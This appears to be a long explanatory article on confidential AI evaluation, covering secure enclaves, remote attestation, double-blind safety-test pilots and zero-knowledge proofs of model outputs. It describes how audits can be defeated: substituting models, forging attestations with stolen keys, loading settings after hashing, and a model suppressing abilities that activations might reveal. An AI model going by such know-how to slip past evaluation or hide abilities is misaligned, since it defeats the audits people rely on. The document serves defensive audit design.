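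An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that is created when the enclave starts and destroyed when the enclave stops. No software on the machine can read that key, including software run by the cloud company that owns it. Trask and colleagues point out that this protects one customer from a cloud company, whereas a test in which both sides have secrets must protect two customers from each other. The two sides must therefore agree in advance on exactly what software the enclave will run.

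### From approved code to a signed score

Details vary, but a test of the chemistry model would go roughly like this.

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side shares a mock version of its secret, such as a toy model or ten invented requests, so that the other can write and try out its code.
3. Both sides submit the code that will run the model, send the requests and process the replies. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
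4. Each side asks the enclave for a remote attestation and checks it.
5. If the attestation is correct, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted requests, along with keys that only this enclave can use.
6. The enclave decrypts both and runs the approved code.
7. The agreed results leave with a signed record, and the enclave erases everything else and shuts down.

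Remote attestation relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program, and the chip signs the hashes. The signed statement includes a random number that the verifier chooses, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. It also includes a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave, so people can encrypt secrets that only that enclave can read. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at the start, and doesn't slow down individual replies.

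A hash is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want *reproducible builds*, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and so the same hash. If the developer substituted a different program, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

A side that shows the other all its code can give away trade secrets, because the code that runs a model may reveal the model's design. Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of its code. A program then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as basic arithmetic, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

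### What the signed record contains

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a record that links a result to one model and one test, and proposes publishing it in a public log.

| In the record | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the enclave's software | That it matches the published source code | That the source code has no flaws |
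| Hash of the weights | That another report covers the same model | That customers get this model |
| Hashes of the test code and questions | That another model took the same test | That the questions are any good |
| The result | That nobody has altered it since it left the enclave | That the grading rule was sound |
| The chip's signature | That it matches the manufacturer's certificate | That nobody has stolen the chip's key |

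Matching hashes make scores comparable, as they do in Duddu and colleagues' property cards. If the records for 985 and 970 contain the same hashes for the test code and questions, a buyer knows, without seeing the code or questions, that both models received the same requests and the same grading.

### Attestable Audits: a small model on slow hardware

Schnabl and colleagues' design has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave shrinks the model by rounding its weights, then signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and smaller versions. The second stage is the test. In the third, the developer serves customers from an enclave that accepts only weights with an audited hash, and each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its test score. Customers could then check that a reply came from the assessed model, which would solve the substitution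 problem for closed models.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a summarising task, and ToxicChat, which tests for toxic replies. Speeds and prices are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave, no GPU | Ordinary computer, no GPU | Ordinary computer with a GPU |
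|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary computer without a GPU (the type of chip that normally runs AI models) and, by Schnabl and colleagues' prices, about 48 times as much as an ordinary computer with one. They give 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that figure compares the two ordinary computers. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expected an enclave with one to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

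A single test is affordable even at 48 times the cost. If the 1,000 chemistry replies averaged 300 tokens each, generating them would cost about $17 and take about 45 hours in the enclave, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. The enclave would be too slow for serving customers, since few would wait almost three minutes for a reply of that length.

To fit the enclave's limited memory, the prototype ran a version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits. The GPU version was not rounded this way, which probably explains much of its higher MMLU score. The two versions differed by only one toxic reply in 500, but 500 prompts are too few to rule out a real difference. The signed link between the original and the rounded model shows only that the second was made from the first, so a careful developer would test the version it sells.

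### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sets of unreleased prompts

A rehearsal in 2024 preceded the first trial with real secrets on both sides. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested the procedure with stand-ins. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. As *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes, anyone could already obtain both, so a leak would have done no harm.

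In August 2026 Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the results in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, tested the model with AILuminate prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both trials ran on PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for submitting, approving and running code on data that the other side can't see.

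| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Test | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts from two organisations |
| Host | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud |
| Code | Reviewers could read all of it | Reviewers could not inspect some of Google's |
| Published figures | 28 minutes in total, 1 minute 11 seconds of it waiting for the machine | No scores, prompt counts or running times |

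According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves. An enclave's signature could therefore cover the replies in such a test but not the grades, for which readers would have to trust AVERI.

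Trask and colleagues' technical report describes three weaknesses. Some of the code went unchecked because rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work for Google's engineers. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Finally, a Google service verified and signed the attestation, although Google also owned the model, hosted the machine and wrote the unchecked code.

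This leaves the prompts less well protected than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the technical report implies. But the pilot was still a big improvement on API access, which can leak prompts into training data by accident. To get the prompts in the pilot, Google would have had to deliberately tamper with its own system. Accidents may well be the more common way for tests to leak, so protection against them is useful even to an evaluator who doesn't fully trust the developer.

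Readers cannot judge the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from the pilot, because the participants did not publish its scores. The pilot also provides little evidence about overhead. The technical report gives a figure of less than 5%, but it comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than from the pilot. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, and Google has released much more capable ones since. Every detailed account so far comes from an organisation that took part.

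The pilot does show that a large developer's security and legal staff will agree to such a test, and getting agreement had been the harder problem. In the 2024 rehearsal, people spent almost 27 of the 28 minutes agreeing on the computation, even though everyone was on the same call and nothing secret was at stake. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are still the main bottleneck.

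Governments are interested in making this kind of testing routine. The US standards agency NIST has announced that CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, will work with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential. In Brussels, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) advertised a proposal for a European pilot, and its discussion panel included officials from the EU's AI Office.

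### Looking inside a model with 744 billion parameters

Both of these trials studied only a model's replies. An evaluator may also want to examine its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing a reply. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that these can reveal problems questions alone can't reliably detect, such as abilities that a model is suppressing or dangerous knowledge that training failed to remove. Activations might show whether the chemistry model had forgotten how to make a nerve agent or had only learned to refuse.

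Tlaie and Farrell proposed letting evaluators analyse a model without being able to copy it. Alejandro Tlaie then tested the idea at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in the outcome, although their published figures are not especially flattering.

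Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in confidential mode. It added vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI safety institute that copies out activations while the model runs. This work was 33% slower in the enclave than without one, while ordinary use of a model is only about 5% to 7% slower in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead with the tool at 33% to 38%, but their detailed figures suggest that the 38% comes from a different model. The times below appear to be for that model.

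| | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | – |
| Shortcut off, vllm-lens on | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

The shortcut in the table explains most of the difference. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the computer's main processor to produce one token. Normally the software records these instructions once and replays them for each token with a single command. But vllm-lens turns the recording off because it has to run its own code between the model's layers, and a replay would skip that code. The main processor must then send every instruction separately.

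An enclave has to encrypt this traffic between the processor and the GPU, while calculations on the GPU itself run at nearly full speed. Encryption therefore adds little time when there is little traffic. In the table, the enclave added about 0.05 seconds with the shortcut on and about 0.53 seconds with it off. Copying activations accounted for very little of the slowdown.

The percentages also leave out a larger slowdown. Turning the shortcut off made the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. Inspecting the model inside an enclave took almost five times as long as running it normally outside one. An evaluator could probably tolerate that for a test of 1,000 requests, and most of the delay would occur even if the evaluator ran the tool outside an enclave.

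Software designed for enclaves should perform better. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching the shortcut off only for the layers under inspection. Phala, which also sells confidential computing, found a similar problem in a popular program for running models. One of the program's default settings saves about 3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary machine but adds about 4 milliseconds in an enclave, so changing the setting would help.

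### What may leave the enclave

An enclave protects secrets only if the results don't reveal them. A score out of 1,000 contains at most about 10 bits of information, but activations can contain far more. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record of the activations for one 500-token reply would take up 640 megabytes and reveal a good deal about the model's design.

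Limiting how much data may leave the enclave would protect the weights well. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1's weights would fill 744 gigabytes, so an evaluator allowed to take out one megabyte a day would need about 2,000 years to copy them. The same limit wouldn't protect the evaluator's questions, because 1,000 requests of 200 characters each fit in a fifth of a megabyte. It also wouldn't protect short secrets about the model, such as its number of layers. Both sides therefore need to agree on the size, content and recipients of each output.

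Data can also leak in unplanned ways. If a program crashes, its error message might include the request it was processing. The team behind the 2024 rehearsal warned that in large clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of an AI system.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements without the raw parameters and controls the release of results. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain has since demonstrated parts of a similar arrangement, including controls on what evaluators can export.

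These controls make it harder to explore, because an evaluator who notices something odd in the activations needs fresh approval for the code to examine it more closely. If each approval took as long as in the 2024 rehearsal, 20 follow-up questions would take more than nine hours, and a developer worried about its secrets would probably take much longer. The two sides could save time by approving a set of common analyses in advance. This would suit routine checks, and running the same ones on every model would make the results comparable, but it would be less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of.

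Secrecy about the test also makes the results less useful to the developer. If the chemistry developer learns only that 15 requests got through, it can't tell which safeguard failed. The evaluator could describe the failures in general terms, or hand over a few of the requests and replace them in the test with new ones.

### Who can still cheat

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. The chip's lowest layers of software are secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them, and a leak of the signing keys would let others forge attestations. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that every customer gets the same secret software, because this makes it hard to target one victim. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud, so users had to trust it for both.

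Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also gives attackers more places to steal the weights or the questions. Suppose each of three manufacturers' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. To forge every attestation, somebody would need all three to be broken, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. But one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%.

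The machine's host is a more pressing worry. During 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on Intel and AMD processors and read memory that was supposed to be sealed. One team extracted keys that sign attestations. A dishonest host with such a key could produce a convincing attestation for software that was not running in an enclave. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access, so customers have to rely on the security of the building.

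This weakens the argument, made in the technical report on the Gemini pilot, that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave's privacy. The pilot used Intel's technology in Google's own cloud, so Google might have been able to do so without Intel's help, though nothing suggests that it tried. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) had already observed that the physical security of such devices is not designed for untrusted operators. In a double-blind test, though, the evaluator often has reason to distrust the operator.

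Moving the machine to the evaluator's premises would put the developer's weights at risk instead of the evaluator's test. Stolen weights would harm a developer far more than a leaked test would harm most evaluators, so developers will probably insist on hosting the machine. A guarded building that neither side controls would be fairer. Until one exists, evaluators could run disposable questions on the developer's machines and hold back the questions they use to compare models for use with a host they trust more.

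Mistakes in the software can matter as much as flaws in the hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that WhatsApp built to run AI on private messages inside enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments (TEEs). Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers get around the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had calculated the hash of its software. A malicious employee could have used those settings to run other code, and an evaluator who checked only the hash would not have noticed, because the attestation would have looked normal. The report also describes the fixes.

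The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defence. The same seems true for AI tests, where an enclave is a useful addition to a contract and a guarded building but can't adequately replace them. An enclave also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives the example of insecure backups, which could expose a model's weights however well the enclave works.

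Somebody also has to confirm that the developer loaded the weights of the model it sells, because the developer could substitute another model and still produce a genuine attestation. Serving customers from enclaves as well, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would fix this, but the developer would have to change how it runs its whole service. Alternatively, a reviewer working inside the company could watch staff copy the weights from the live system.

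An evaluator with no such access could send the same harmless but borderline questions, such as how to store bleach safely, to both the enclave and the public service. If a substituted model treated 5% of these questions differently, a set of 100 would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one mismatch. Some mismatches would occur even if the models were the same, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the public service may have extra filters. The evaluator would need to repeat each question several times and look for consistent differences, especially more refusals in the enclave than in the public service.

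## Proving a result without revealing the model

Readers who accept a result from an enclave have to trust the chip maker and anyone who can access the machine. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The developer runs the test on its own computers and publishes a file that anyone can use to confirm that a particular model produced the results. The file reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the results reveal. For years, this method was too slow to be practical for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released a system that could prove the results of a test the size of the chemistry test in about three hours on a single GPU, though with restrictions that few commercial chatbots could meet.

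### From a model to a list of equations

The process has five steps.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the test and records every calculation.
3. It turns the calculations into *arithmetic constraints*, equations built from addition and multiplication that hold only if every step was correct.
4. It produces a short proof that it knows secret numbers which satisfy all the equations and match the commitment.
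5. Anyone with the commitment, the requests and the claimed result can check the proof.

A model with a single artificial neuron is enough to show what the constraints look like. The neuron multiplies two inputs by two secret weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If the public inputs are 3 and 5 and the secret weights are 4 and −2, the record is:

4 × 3 = 12

−2 × 5 = −10

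12 + (−10) = 2

(2, 2) is in the table

The last line replaces negative totals with zero, a step that addition and multiplication can't easily express. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain in their survey that proof systems use a table of allowed pairs for such steps. Here, the table pairs −1 with 0 and 2 with 2. A developer that had committed to these weights could not claim an output of 7 without breaking at least one line.

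Because publishing the record would reveal the weights, the developer encodes it as a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 7 but with a huge number of terms, and commits to that polynomial. A certain equation between polynomials holds for every value of x if every line of the record is correct. If any line is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at only a small fraction of the possible values. For example, two different polynomials whose highest power is one million agree at no more than a million values, so if the checker picks a value at random from about 10<sup>38</sup>, a false record has less than one chance in 10<sup>32</sup> of passing. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights from the few values the developer reveals.

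In early systems, the checker had to pick the random values in a live exchange. Most systems now calculate them by hashing the developer's commitments. The developer can't choose commitments to suit the values, because changing the commitments changes the values. Since no live exchange is needed, any number of readers can check the same file, even years later.

A proof system of this kind needs three properties.

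- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and the developer follows the procedure, the checker accepts the proof.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the developer has almost no chance of producing a proof that the checker accepts.
- *Zero knowledge*: the checker learns only that the claim is true. Cryptographers establish this by showing that a program without the weights could imitate everything the checker sees, provided it could fix the random values in advance.

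Most proof systems for AI models are *zk-SNARKs*, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is small and quick to check compared with the original computation. "Of knowledge" means that the proof shows the developer knows weights that match the hash. Proving only that such weights exist would be worthless, because a hash is far shorter than the weights it stands for, so many sets of weights must share each hash, even though nobody can find two of them.

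### The statement behind "98.5% refused"

Suppose a developer claims that its model refused a share *a* of *n* requests. The proof then has to establish that the developer knows weights W and a salt r such that

Com(W, r) = c

and

(1/n) × Σ g(x<sub>i</sub>, f(W, x<sub>i</sub>)) = a

Here c is the published commitment, and f runs the model on request x<sub>i</sub> to get a reply. The grading rule g gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and Σ adds the grades for all n requests. For the chemistry claim, n is 1,000 and a is 0.985. For an ordinary accuracy score, g would compare each reply with the correct answer.

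| Part of the statement | Public or secret |
|---|---|
| Architecture (the layout that f follows) | Public |
| Commitment c | Public |
| Number of requests n and score a | Public |
| Grading rule g | Public |
| Requests x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> | Public, or hidden behind a second commitment |
| Weights W and salt r | Secret |
| Intermediate calculations | Secret |
| Replies | Secret only if the proof includes the grading |

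Developers of leading models will dislike the first row, because many treat the architecture as a trade secret. Proof systems for AI generally reveal the architecture, since checking a proof requires knowing which equations the weights should satisfy.

The last row depends on how the developer packages its proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple bundle with one proof per test item. Readers can calculate the score themselves and look for things the developer didn't report, such as lower accuracy for some groups of people. But they also get every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead publish a further proof that confirms all the individual proofs are valid and reveals only the score. The chemistry developer would need this second kind because it can't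 publish the 15 replies that got through.

If the developer hides the replies, the proof must also cover the grading. If an AI model grades them, the developer must prove that model's calculations too, which would roughly double the computation if the grader is the same size as the model being tested. If chemists grade them, no proof can cover their judgement. The chemists could sign the grades, but readers would have to trust them.

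### From handwritten digits to 400 billion parameters

South and colleagues called their packages *verifiable evaluation attestations*. They used EZKL, a toolkit that converts a model in a standard file format into arithmetic constraints. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for a whole test took up less than 100 megabytes. They also tried a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for every token it generated. The developer could generate these proofs in parallel, because the model could write the whole reply first.

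*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeatable audit procedure, called ZKMLOps, that uses such proofs. In the paper's example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved model run on approved data. When the auditor's request arrives, the bank's technical staff write down the audit's purpose, the part of the system it covers, the proof method and that method's weaknesses. Software then runs the setup, the exchange of keys, the proof and the check in order, and records the files each step uses.

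On a desktop computer, generating a proof for a credit-risk network with 7,800 parameters (learned numbers, mostly weights) took 0.7 seconds, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Proofs for image-recognition networks with 0.4 million to 3.5 million parameters all took just under eight seconds, because the toolkit padded the networks to the same size. These times are a poor guide to chatbots, which can have 100,000 times as many parameters.

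Zero-knowledge proofs remained slow for language models for some time. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, without describing the experiment. At that speed, proving 1,000 replies of 300 tokens would take almost a year and a half. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model.

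Two much faster systems followed. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, but according to noze it released nothing that outsiders could use to repeat the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, with its code, in November and reported results on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model.

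孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that had already produced a proof for the same model.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100, a data-centre GPU |
| Tokens in the test | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Time to produce one proof | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 19 megabytes |
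| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

The two tests set up the task differently, and the H100 is a much more powerful machine, so FlashProve's software doesn't explain all of the gap in proving time. But more powerful hardware doesn't reduce the size of a proof, and FlashProve's is about 5,000 times smaller.

### How FlashProve works

The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A reader downloads roughly 6 megabytes once, then one proof for each request.

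Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Each of its expert layers sends every token through one of 128 specialised parts, called experts, and through a part that all tokens share, so about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place and the model's choice of expert. If the choice weren't proved, a dishonest developer could send tokens to the wrong expert. The proof doesn't reveal which expert the model chose.

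The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, too much for one GPU, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them a section at a time. It also processes several requests at once, because they can share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. It handles about 17 tokens a second with one request and about 110 with 24 requests. With 64 requests it reaches 123, but Razzaq notes that this isn't reliable on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

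Proving still takes much more GPU time than running the model. Anthropic compared proving with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on eight H100s. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long per GPU, and about 94 times as long when vLLM was busiest. 孙 explains that the baseline is *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads text it already has. Writing new text is slower per token, so the overhead for a full conversation should be lower than these figures.

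### The cost of proving 1,000 requests

Suppose the chemistry developer has 1,000 requests, each taking up 1,024 tokens including the reply. That makes 1,024,000 tokens, so at 110 tokens a second:

1,024,000 / 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds ≈ 2.6 GPU-hours

Renting the GPU would cost about $8, assuming a price of $3 an hour. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, at 18.78 megabytes each.

A reader checking the proofs one after another, using 24 threads on each, would need about 4.7 hours. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single thread can check a proof in about 21 seconds. If 24 threads each checked a different proof at that speed, the whole job would take about 15 minutes.

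The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. According to 孙's account of the technical report, each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. Counting only output tokens, FlashProve checked about one every nine seconds.

One token is enough for a multiple-choice test, because the answer is a single letter. A single token is nearly useless for the chemistry test, because a reply that starts with "I" might continue "can't help with that" or "would start with the following reagents".

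Anthropic also tested proofs that check every token of a reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. This is expected, because a model processing a finished text calculates its top-ranked next token at every position, so one pass produces everything needed for the check. A separate proof for each output token would take an enormous amount of computation. The table assumes 300-token replies and proofs of the same size throughout.

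| What the proofs cover | Proofs | GPU time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of each reply | 1,000 | 2.6 hours | 19 gigabytes |
| Every token, with one proof per reply | 1,000 | About 2.6 hours | About 19 gigabytes |
| Every token, with one proof per token | 300,000 | About 780 hours | About 5.6 terabytes |

The second row is the relevant one for an assurance report. Even with a grader of the same size inside the proof, the test would cost less than $20 in GPU time, so GPU cost is no longer a good reason for refusing to prove the result of a short test. The engineering would cost much more, since FlashProve is a research prototype built around one model.

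### What the prototype can't yet prove

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including both prompt and reply. A direct chemistry question and a 300-token answer fit easily. A long jailbreak, a conversation that builds up to a dangerous request, or a model that reasons at length before answering would often exceed the limit. The instructions that many developers put before every conversation might also exceed it. Attestable's limit is about 16 times higher.

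The proofs also apply only to a model that always picks its highest-scoring token. Commercial chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, so a request refused nine times can succeed on the tenth. A model that always picks the top token gives the same reply to the same request every time, so its proved refusal rate doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed when tokens are picked at random. One remedy would be to fix the random choices in advance with a published seed, a number from which anyone can recreate them, and to include those choices in the proof.

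Number formats cause a third problem. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI models normally use decimals. Anthropic started from a public version of Llama 4 Maverick with weights rounded to four bits and converted it to whole numbers, so the proofs apply to the converted model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error of modern toolkits at up to one part in 1,000. They want the software architect who plans the proof to check that the error is below the regulator's threshold.

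A tiny error can change which token is selected when two tokens have almost equal scores. If the converted model and the one on sale selected different tokens once in every 1,000, about 26% of 300-token replies would contain at least one mismatch, and an honest developer would fail a strict check on those replies. The developer could avoid this by selling the converted model. Otherwise, it should publish how often the two versions disagree and how much their refusal rates differ.

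### Proofs compared with enclaves

An enclave can hide the evaluator's requests from the developer and the developer's weights from the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof hides only the secrets of the party that produces it, in this case the developer, which has to see the requests to run the model on them. A second commitment could keep the requests from the public, but the developer could still train on them.

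| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what readers trust | The cryptography and the checking software | The chip maker, the approved software and the machine's host |
| Overhead | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of reading the same text | About 5% to 7% in ordinary use |
| Can the developer read the test? | Yes | Not if the enclave works |
| Where the weights are | On the developer's own machines | In the enclave, encrypted |
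| Who can check the result later | Anyone with the proof, the inputs and an ordinary computer | Anyone willing to rely on the chip's signature |
| Largest model mentioned here | 400 billion parameters | 744 billion parameters |

Evaluators with secret tests should therefore prefer enclaves, while proofs are better suited to public tests or questions that the evaluator is about to retire. An evaluator could also combine the two by running its secret requests in an enclave and publishing some when it retires them. The developer could then prove that the committed model gives the same replies to the published requests, so readers could check part of the enclave's result without trusting the chip.

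A proof still requires trust. Scaramuzza and colleagues write that it "relocates" trust from the developer's honesty to the soundness of the cryptography and the link between the proof and the files it describes. People also have to trust the software. Anthropic released two checking programs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language in which computers can verify mathematical proofs. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

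Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs, which is a bigger risk for the developer than for readers. A sound checker will reject a proof if the program makes a mistake in the calculations, but a mistake in the random numbers that hide the weights may produce a proof that passes and leaks information about them. Anthropic's test offers little reassurance about such leaks because it used Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download.

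Proofs also differ in how long they will remain trustworthy. A large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind EZKL's proofs, allowing someone to forge them. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum attacks much better. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept the weaker kind of proof for a single bank audit with a life of five to ten years, because its proofs are smaller and faster to check.

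Checking a FlashProve proof requires the request and the reply, so the public can't safely check proofs of dangerous exchanges. For the chemistry test, the developer could publish proofs for harmless exchanges, but only a trusted evaluator could check the 15 replies that got through. The public could verify the count of 985 without seeing any replies only if somebody added the grading and scoring proofs that South and colleagues describe.

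### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof doesn't show whether the test was hard enough, so readers still need the test requests or an evaluator's opinion of them. They also need to know what the proof covers. If the developer sells its model with an output filter but proves only what the model wrote before filtering, the published failure rate might be much higher than the rate customers would experience.

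A proof also does not show that the developer has disclosed every result, because it can establish that a computation took place but not that no others did. The same limit applies to one use that Anthropic suggests, in which regulators check that a company is using its hardware to serve customers instead of training a more powerful model. 孙 points out that the company could prove all its customer work while training another model.

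This makes proofs better at showing how much work was done than at showing that no results were hidden. Anthropic gives the example of a company proving that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. A safety tester could similarly prove a minimum number of jailbreak attempts. The tester would still need something like the numbered register of test plans to show that there were no further attempts with worse results.

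Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof doesn't show how much computing went into a reply. Buyers therefore shouldn't treat it as evidence that they are getting the work of a model as large as the one advertised.

Finally, the substitution problem remains, because the committed model may not be the one that customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap". To close the gap with proofs alone, the developer would also have to prove that the committed model produced its everyday replies. For a service with a million 1,024-token requests a day, FlashProve would need about 108 GPUs running continuously and would produce 19 terabytes of proofs daily.

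Proving a random 1% of replies would take only about one GPU. South and colleagues also suggest letting customers or auditors challenge any reply that looks suspicious, perhaps for a fee. The developer would then have to prove that the committed model could have produced it. Either way, the proof arrives after the reply, too late for a customer who has already acted on it. An auditor can tolerate that delay, provided that someone other than the developer chooses which replies to prove, and does so only after the developer has sent them.
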